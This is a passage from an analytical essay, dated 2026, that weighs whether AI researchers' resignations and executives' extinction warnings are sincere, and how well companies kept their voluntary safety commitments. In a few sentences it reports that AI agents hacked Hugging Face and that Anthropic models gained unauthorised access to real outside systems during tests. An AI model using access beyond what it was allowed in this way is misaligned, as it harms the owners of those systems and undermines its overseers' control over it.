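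Listeners might suspect AI executives of either kind of bias the researchers studied. Executives may have spent so long among people who fear AI that they no longer hear opposing views, or they may be telling investors and regulators what suits their company. The effect also depends on listeners knowing the speaker's interest. A warning about one's own product seems to go against that interest, unless the listener thinks fear helps sell the product.

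### Four people who left

People normally give up more by resigning than by issuing a warning, so a resignation should be better evidence of sincerity. Four departures since 2023 show how much both what people give up and the public reaction can vary.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Hinton had previously thought general AI was decades away and that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He was 75 and famous, so he had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would have. But he was warning about the results of his own life's work, which is hard to explain as self-interest.

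Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about the company's priorities. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Leike had seen how the company treated his team, so he was well placed to make that charge. A sceptic could answer that department heads often think their departments deserve more, and that within weeks he joined Anthropic, a direct competitor.

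Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying "the world is in peril". Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes him as saying that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". But he didn't identify any decision that had gone wrong, so readers could believe the whole letter and still not know what Anthropic should have done differently. He blamed a series of connected crises as well as AI, and was considering a poetry degree. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) reads the letter as a lament rather than an accusation.

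That same month Dylan Scandinaro, another safety researcher, left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. According to VKTR, he too wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI. People give similar warnings whether they are leaving an AI lab or joining one, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what they are willing to give up.

Jacob Coxon was the least senior of the four, but his post reached by far the most people. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining work, most of it at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the thread, part of which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces. He argued that the companies' safety work, though he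 did not call it fake, was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems, according to the summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Person | Departure | What leaving cost him | Reported views of his post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Google, May 2023 | A job, late in a celebrated career | No comparable figure; he gave his warning in a newspaper interview |
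| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | His position, though he soon had one at Anthropic | 6.1 million |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | His job, after about two years | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | His job and all his Anthropic shares | 169 million in five days |

Willingness to make a personal sacrifice can't alone explain why Coxon's post spread so much further. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a further confidentiality agreement, although he expected the refusal to cost him his shares. His refusal was also a sign of sincerity, but news of it never reached an audience like Coxon's.

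### What Coxon gave up

Anthropic employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares outright, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Two months after he resigned, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

His sacrifice is informative because of its timing. Someone who wanted attention as well as money could have waited two months, collected his shares and then published the same thread. An impatient attention-seeker might still have left in September, while people were alarmed about the Hugging Face hack and before Anthropic's stock market debut, but he would have given up a lot of money to publish a few weeks earlier.

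He also made an awkward admission. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. This weakens his charge that the company was acting irresponsibly, but it makes him easier to believe, since someone inventing a scandal would hardly volunteer it. By his own account he had already told his bosses about his concerns and considered a safety role. He decided that even this would feel like "being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*

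Sceptics noticed that Coxon's announcement was planned. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. This shows that he wanted publicity, but someone who sincerely believed that everyone was in danger would want it too, so the planning is weak evidence of whether he meant what he wrote.

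His OpenAI shares damaged his reputation more. At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" but said he was keeping them because "I like money, bro". People ridiculed him online, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which carries an AFP interview. He did not name the organisations. The promise will become a costly signal when he pays, and OpenAI is not expected to go public until 2027.

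People ridiculed his integrity because he accused a company of gambling with human lives while hoping to profit from his shares in it. But he was also arguing against his own financial interest, since those shares would probably lose value if governments took his advice and slowed OpenAI down.

### Support from inside Anthropic

Earlier critics had usually left their companies without much public support from former colleagues. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety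 researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

paddo thinks these replies explain why the post went viral. The timing fits. X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and the numbers place Hubinger's reply about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post and Marks's about six hours after it. Hubinger's reply therefore came early enough to affect most of the spread. But the post may already have been spreading fast by then, and that may be why Hubinger replied.

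The support from Coxon's colleagues is strongest for his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks know what they think and hear what their colleagues think, so they are excellent witnesses on this point. They also had something to lose, since they were contradicting their employer's reassuring message weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

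Their replies give much less support to his claim that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A reader could take his statement as honesty about a hard problem or as an admission that the company should stop.

The replies also don't show that AI is likely to kill everyone. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. Colleagues who read the same research and talk to each other every day can share the same mistake, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. Nolan mentions a wider group, the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 by the research organisation AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the risk of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically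 about losing control of AI. The survey shows that the worry extends beyond two companies, but it still measures opinion about something that has never happened.

Axios reports that many people dismissed Hubinger's reply as either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing before the stock market listing. thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, answers that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their staff from talking about extinction. He says Anthropic's staff in particular face cultural pressure to stay quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak.

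Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo complains that saying so "cost nothing and changed nothing". Amodei certainly risked little by saying it, and both a sincere leader and a cynical one would have had reason to do so when so many people were angry. Anthropic's later decision to delay its main training run is better evidence of his sincerity, because it put the company at some risk of falling behind its rivals, which a chief executive who only wanted good publicity would have tried to avoid.

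### Why did this warning spread?

Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023, so the message alone can't explain the reaction. The audience may have been more receptive this time. When Hinton resigned, ChatGPT was about five months old and there was no real backlash against AI. By September 2026, Americans were already angry about data centres, and OpenAI's agents had recently hacked a real company.

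Sharma's resignation is a partial test of this explanation. By Lichtenberg's account, opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left, yet his post got less than a fiftieth as many views as Coxon's. The audience may have become much more receptive over the next seven months, or it may matter that Coxon made a clear accusation and Sharma did not, but it is hard to tell from so few cases.

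Politicians also helped keep the story in the news. By the next afternoon Senator Chris Murphy had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and even Ted Cruz, one of the Senate's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, had called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Their statements can't have started the post's spread, because it was already famous when they reacted to it, but they may have brought it to people who don't use X.

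A less flattering explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, whatever the evidence, so each person who repeats it makes others more likely to believe and repeat it. Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason either to doubt him or to believe him over Sharma or Hinton.

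thezvi and paddo prefer to call it a preference cascade. In that kind of cascade people already hold a view but keep it to themselves, until enough others speak up that it feels safe to join them. The difference matters because an availability cascade gives people new beliefs, while a preference cascade reveals old ones.

A preference cascade is the better explanation for staff at the laboratories. More than a thousand of them had signed the letter on pacing AI development in July, and Coxon wrote that executives "express fear privately" while trying to sound sensible in the press. There is some evidence of a cascade among the public too, since most Americans in Verasight's June survey were already at least somewhat concerned about losing control of AI. But the belief that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is much stronger than that concern, and repetition may have led some people to adopt it.

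### Reach and belief

Reported view counts for Coxon's post differ mainly because reporters checked at different times. Mills reported over 115 million views on the evening of 9 September, about a day after the post. Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million the following afternoon, and paddo counted 169 million on 13 September, so about nine-tenths of those views came within two days of the post. The figures for Leike and Sharma come from an article by Lichtenberg, who used generative AI for research, although an editor checked the article. They are good enough for a rough comparison, because even a large error would leave Coxon far ahead.

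X can count several views from the same user, for instance one on a phone and one on a computer, so the number of views can be higher than the number of people. Lichtenberg is wrong to treat Coxon's view count as "over 100 million accounts" endorsing the idea that AI could be catastrophic. Many of those views must have come from people who scrolled past, disagreed or came back to read the arguments.

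Likes and reposts are a better measure of approval, though still a poor one, partly because people also repost things to mock them. By paddo's count, Coxon's post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. Sharma's had about 5,000 reposts for 1 million views, or one for every 200, so people who saw it were about five times as likely to repost it. This is probably because a post with a small audience mostly reaches people who already care about the subject, while a viral one also reaches many who don't.

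Polls give much clearer evidence of a rise in attention than of a rise in belief. After the resignation, the pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same research, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. We can't tell how much of that belief was due to Coxon without results for the same question from just before 8 September.

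Coxon's effect on lawmakers is easier to see. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, used to struggle to get their attention. After Coxon resigned, Soares said, about six representatives came to a Washington meeting that he had arranged with one of them, "frantically asking a bunch of questions". Coxon was also due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on AI in October. Giving up an hour for a meeting is a stronger sign of interest than posting that AI is scary, but it is far less risky for a politician than voting for a law that the industry opposes.

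People can also believe a warning and still find it unhelpful. Forlini complains that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger. That is a little unfair, because Coxon's thread suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, and by November he was telling AFP that only political action would slow the companies down. But most of his readers could do nothing to bring about such a ban, and people may stop listening to warnings they can't act on.

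### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift safeguards that kept the US government from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reports that by March Anthropic was under a government ban, while OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon.

Anthropic gave up government business and the administration's goodwill. In July 2025, the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A ban can lose a company more than one contract, because other customers may worry about using a supplier the government has shut out. OpenAI gained a powerful customer and risked its reputation.

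The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will keep some of its promises under pressure. Its strength depends on how many insincere companies would have done the same. A company that cared only about its image might still have refused if it expected grateful customers and idealistic recruits to make up for the lost business. In the invented example, that would put the figure for insincere leaders nearer 10% than 2%, so the listener should be impressed but not certain.

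Anthropic was also defending limits on how customers use its models. A company can be sincere about those limits and still race to build more powerful models, which is what the marchers outside its offices object to. The dispute is therefore better evidence that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance than that it would join a pause.

OpenAI's deal is weaker evidence against OpenAI, because many sincere companies would also have accepted such a contract, just as most sincere leaders in the example do not take the costly step. OpenAI could also argue that a supplier has more influence over how the military uses AI than a banned company does. Whether that is true depends on the contract's terms and who can enforce them.

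Some users responded with QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Cancelling is stronger evidence of distrust in OpenAI than a poll answer, but it isn't much of a sacrifice when several rival chatbots are equally easy to use. A pledge to cancel is weaker evidence than cancelling, because people may sign it and keep their subscription, or may never have had one. People might also quit because they dislike President Trump or oppose military uses of AI, without having a view on whether OpenAI is honest about safety.

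Most of the public probably did not take sides. In Morning Consult's brand survey that spring, most Americans still had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and a costly signal can't persuade people who haven't heard of it. Democrats' average trust in ten AI brands had fallen by that April, which looks more like growing unease with the whole industry than a shift in trust from OpenAI to Anthropic, although the average could hide such a shift.

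Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the Axios Harris reputation poll is more encouraging for the company. The dispute may have contributed to that lead, but Anthropic was already known for caution beforehand.

OpenAI could show how much the boycott mattered by publishing weekly cancellations from before and after the Pentagon deal. Google could publish the same figures for Gemini, which would show whether people were leaving OpenAI specifically or paying for fewer chatbots. A short survey of people who cancelled could then distinguish those who no longer believed OpenAI's safety statements from those who believed them but objected to the deal.

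## Are executives' warnings of catastrophe a form of marketing?

Critics who call the warnings marketing usually combine four claims:

- Warnings advertise how powerful a company's product is.
- They encourage governments to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow.
- They draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing.
- The executives don't believe what they are saying.

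An executive could fully believe a warning and still profit from it, so evidence for the first three claims does not support the last.

### Advertising a powerful product

Luccioni and LaCroix argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) that saying a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power" and therefore its market value. They describe the fear of AI as a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the real harm. They consider it unusual because moral panics normally target a marginal group, whereas here the people raising the alarm are selling the thing they warn about. The paper is theoretical and has no data on whether warnings raise sales or share prices.

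The marketing argument is more plausible for AI than for most dangerous products. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, notes that the nuclear industry always played down its risks. The risk of a meltdown doesn't make a reactor better at generating electricity, but an AI model that can break into computers is probably also good at writing software, so a warning about its hacking gives customers a reason to want it.

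In April 2026, Sam Altman accused a competitor, Anthropic, of "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. He was referring to Anthropic giving only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model while warning about the model's hacking ability. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared this to threatening people with a bomb and offering to sell them a bomb shelter for $100 million.

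Altman had a commercial reason to belittle a rival's product launch. Anthropic's warning could be good marketing and still be true, and later incidents showed that AI hacking was a real danger. Three months later, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has since disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

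The usual reply to the marketing claim is that frightening people is bad for business. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. Opposition has also become expensive. In 2025, 48 data centre projects worth more than $150 billion were delayed or did not go ahead, although much of the opposition to them has nothing to do with extinction.

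There is no sign that the warnings hurt Anthropic's sales. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300%, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. These figures don't show that the warnings helped either, because customers may just like Claude. Axios suggests the same message can put off ordinary consumers while attracting investors and large business customers, which would explain how AI became less popular while Anthropic grew.

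*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the investment boom than fear attracting money: ChatGPT made people more interested in investing in AI, and the resulting progress made them more worried about it. Fear and investment would then rise together even if fear had no effect on investment, so the boom does not show that fear attracts money.

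### Rules that suit large companies

The second claim is about regulatory capture. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that fear of catastrophe builds support for licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures. Established laboratories can afford to meet these requirements more easily than small companies or developers who give their models away. In Verasight's June survey, 43% of Americans suspected regulatory capture when asked about the companies' proposed rules.

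As they acknowledge, the effect depends on how lawmakers design the rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a scale that few companies could afford, so small developers had nothing to report. A start-up trying to catch up with the leaders would still have had to report just as it became a serious competitor, although by then it could easily have afforded the paperwork.

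Lobbying by large AI companies does not fit the simple theory that they want expensive safety rules to protect them from competition. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought SB 1047, a California bill that it calls the first real attempt to impose binding AI safety rules in the United States.

The companies may have wanted only rules they had written themselves. Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings helped them argue that nobody else could control their systems. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a September 2023 speech and praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later. This differs from the kind of capture Luccioni and LaCroix describe, because voluntary rules spare the companies from stricter laws but don't keep competitors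 out.

A rule can benefit large companies and still protect the public. Big carmakers can afford crash tests more easily than small ones, but the tests save lives. To prove that a proposed AI rule is mainly self-serving, a critic would need to show that it adds little safety, or that a cheaper rule would protect people just as well.

### Distraction from present harms

Complaints about distraction became more prominent after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

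Kayser-Bril compares the AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new way to avoid regulation, by talking about much larger dangers in the future. Official documents on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, had not mentioned the collapse of society. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. By September, von der Leyen was talking about extinction.

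This timing is suggestive, but ChatGPT also came out between those dates and may have changed officials' minds about what AI could do. The warnings also didn't stop the European Union from passing the AI Act in 2024.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Each participant either read five news items on one topic (AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits) or read nothing, and then rated different risks.

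Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

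*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as support for a general rule that worrying about one danger rarely makes people worry less about another. That seems right for individuals, who can worry about several things at once. But a parliament has limited time for debate, and the experiments did not involve lawmakers or editors. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to count bills, hearings and news articles about present harms before and after major warnings.

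Events in 2026 give the distraction claim little support. Warnings of extinction reached their largest audience that September, yet Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the November midterm elections. They list San Francisco, New York State and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted data centre construction. Attention to these harms clearly did not disappear, though it might have grown even faster without the warnings.

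Their argument about blame is more convincing. When people describe AI as an independent being that might "go rogue", they can forget that a company built it and chose how to run it. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's security failures came to look like unpredictable quirks of its agents. Hoes and Gilardi measured how much people worried about AI, not whom they blamed, so their results don't address this argument. Luccioni and LaCroix think protesters make the same mistake, but that is a little unfair to people who march to particular companies' offices and make demands of named chief executives.

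### Do the executives believe it?

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that its signers were in effect saying "hold me back!", and called this "a form of bluffing". But he also told Popular Science, for its article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, that most of the signers "mean well".

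Kayser-Bril is more suspicious, pointing out that executives such as Elon Musk called for a six-month moratorium in a March 2023 letter and that none of them observed it. This is weak evidence of insincerity, because the letter asked every laboratory to stop, and someone who wants a joint pause can reasonably refuse to pause alone.

Obsolete tests whether fear of extinction is a Big Tech strategy by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about the risk by late 2024. Most dismissed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave. Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech company who had said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. If such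 warnings were good for the whole industry, more of its leaders should have issued them.

This is good evidence against a conspiracy of all the big technology companies, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI and Anthropic use warnings as marketing. Apple and Meta have billions of customers who might not like being frightened, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments limited AI training. A young AI company that needs investors to believe in an enormous future market has more to gain from making its technology sound dangerous.

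Statements from before the companies had anything to sell are better evidence of whether executives mean their warnings. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, and they had no product at the time. Warnings could still have helped both groups recruit idealistic researchers, but recruitment is a much less obvious motive than selling a chatbot.

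Obsolete also recounts a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world, so he apparently thought that talk of AI catastrophe was bad for business.

The article's other main argument, that the founders' warnings softened as their companies grew, has held up less well. This softening would be odd if warnings helped sell products. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. A month later, Dario Amodei published a long essay about AI's benefits. But by September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI agents could take over the internet, while Anthropic was preparing to go public at a huge valuation.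 An honest executive might well have become more alarmed after that summer's hack, but critics could also say that he had a share offering to promote.

Anthropic repeated its warnings in its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to potential investors, writing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI, an online news outlet, argues that before the filing, talking about extinction had few downsides for Anthropic and helped it stand out from its competitors, whereas its officers and directors have to sign a prospectus. But shareholders are more likely to sue a company for leaving out a risk than for exaggerating one, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to mention extinction even if nobody there believed in it. Long lists of risks are also normal in these documents, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO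 filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Even so, Anthropic devoted more of its filing to risks than another AI company under the same law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* reports that risks took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of a September version. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 of 277. The comparison is rough because SpaceX is also a rocket company, but legal caution alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

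The most independent support for the warnings comes from scientists who don't work for the companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, never took a job at a big technology company and has become one of the most prominent people warning of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he issued his main warnings. Both could be wrong, and their agreement doesn't show that Altman or Amodei is sincere, but it shows that people with no product to sell can reach the same conclusion.

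### Sincere, profitable or both?

The marketing, capture and distraction claims could all be true of a sincere executive. He might fear AI, attract investors by saying so, support rules his company can easily afford, and leave politicians with less time to address deepfakes. Capture and distraction are compatible, even though the first implies that companies want regulation and the second that they want to avoid it. A company could welcome strict rules on the most advanced models, which few competitors make, and still oppose rules on discrimination that would affect its existing products.

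None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warning about fires, but the danger of fire is real. If its executives turned out not to care about fires, customers should trust their word less, but they would still need to look at how often houses burn. An executive's motives matter most when listeners have only his word to go on, and much less when there is other evidence, such as a hack that investigators can examine.

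### Safetywashing

Companies can also look responsible by presenting ordinary or commercial work as safety work, which critics call safetywashing. It is hard to identify because the same work often serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model not to delete a customer's files, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company that counts all such work as safety research can report a large safety effort while doing little beyond what it would have done anyway.

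Anthropic used roughly 6% of its research computing power for safety work during one week it sampled in July 2026, according to The Straits Times. That seems low for a company that warns of extinction, though some safety research needs little computing power. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counted as safety work. If half of that work would have gone ahead anyway for commercial reasons, only about 3% of research computing power went to additional work for the sake of safety.

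The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. This is mild evidence that some of the work is more than product improvement, since a company can more easily predict the returns on features that customers want. To check for safetywashing, an outsider would need a list of the projects and would have to judge which ones a company indifferent to catastrophe would also have funded.

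### If they believe it, why do they build it?

The charge of hypocrisy is separate, and it is most serious if the executives are sincere. Their usual answer is that it is better for them to build powerful AI than for someone else to do it. Axios summarises Amodei's version, in which the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors do. The argument needs four premises:

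1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does.
2. This company is more careful than the one that would take its place.
3. A careful company can make the outcome safer by being among the leaders.
4. That benefit outweighs any danger the company adds by speeding up the race.

Someone who accepts all four can fear AI and build it without being a hypocrite. Protesters have an objection to each of them.

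They deny that powerful AI is inevitable, because the labs that call it inevitable are the ones building it, and each cites the others as its reason. Michaël Trazzi's conditional pause would remove that reason. But Amodei rejects a pause partly because of AI's benefits, so his competitors aren't his only reason for building it.

Protesters also doubt that any laboratory is careful enough to deserve an exception. Jacob Coxon said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that, in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, critics published an open letter urging people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that Altman has questioned whether either company fully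 understands the other's safety practices. If they don't, neither can be confident that it is more careful than the other.

A leading laboratory can study the most capable models and has more influence over competitors and lawmakers. These advantages have not yet produced a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger admits. Staying in the lead also puts a company under commercial pressure. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to computing power and data centres, and in its prospectus it described frequent, overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It released a new version of its Opus model 10 days after Amodei's September essay calling for slower progress. A company with such large financial commitments may find it hard to stop when its safety researchers ask it to.

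Even a careful company could do more harm than good by joining the race to build powerful AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company finishes first and 5% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls from 10% to 7.5%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry, and this raises each one's risk by half, the overall risk becomes 11.25%, higher than if the careful company had stayed out. With these numbers, joining reduces the overall risk only if competition raises each company's risk by less than a third.

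Nobody knows the real figures, but the companies acknowledge the problem. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors its models' capabilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Altman warned in November 2026 that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking.

The argument is also convenient for the people who make it. Anthropic's seven co-founders are now worth more than $20 billion each. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which weakens the financial motive but would still leave each of them with about $4 billion. Their financial interest doesn't make any of the premises false, but it is a good reason for someone without a stake in the company to check them, especially the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

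Guido Reichstadter's objection about consent would remain even if all four premises were true. People might be safer because Anthropic builds AI, but they would still have had no say in its decision to do so.

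## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

Outsiders can judge whether a company kept a promise only if the company said what it would do, by when, and what the public would be able to see afterwards. "We will develop AI responsibly" is too vague to judge, but anyone can check a promise to publish safety tests on the day each new flagship model comes out. Some promises depend on an event instead of a date, such as a promise to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous. The company itself usually decides whether that event has happened.

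A company can also withdraw a promise before it comes due. This does not technically break the promise, but people who relied on it lose their protection when they are about to need it. Several of the most important safety commitments made since 2023 have ended this way.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

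Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase copied from the original text. For example, the commitment to research AI's risks to society became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then searched what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each question if its documents showed it had done what the phrase required.

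Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 76%, but two people answering at random would agree on about half. The whole team settled the disagreements, which the researchers blame mainly on the vague wording of the commitments and uneven documentation. If two careful readers often can't agree on whether a company has kept its word, the company can easily claim that it has.

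The average score was 53%:

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce and probably Adobe |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The paper lists Adobe at 36.7%, but this looks like a misprint. Its averages for all 16 companies and for the group that signed in September 2023 are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.

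The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The forum's advice may have helped, but the commitments also make the most sense for its members, since a company that mostly doesn't develop models has few weights of its own to protect.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes average 17%.) The next lowest average was 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Eight companies scored zero on that measure.

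Those zeros on reporting flaws are more damaging. A company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights, because the description could help a thief. But the reporting commitment was about offering rewards, and a reward works only if people know about it. A company that has published nothing about a reward probably hasn't offered a useful one.

The highest average score was 92%, for labelling AI-made images and audio, but it was inflated because companies that made neither could satisfy the requirement without doing anything. Among the eight that did, the average was still 84%. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which is also good advertising, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

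These scores measure disclosure, so the average does not mean the companies broke nearly half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it. A point doesn't prove full compliance either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did, since they might have done the same work anyway.

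### The newest scorecard

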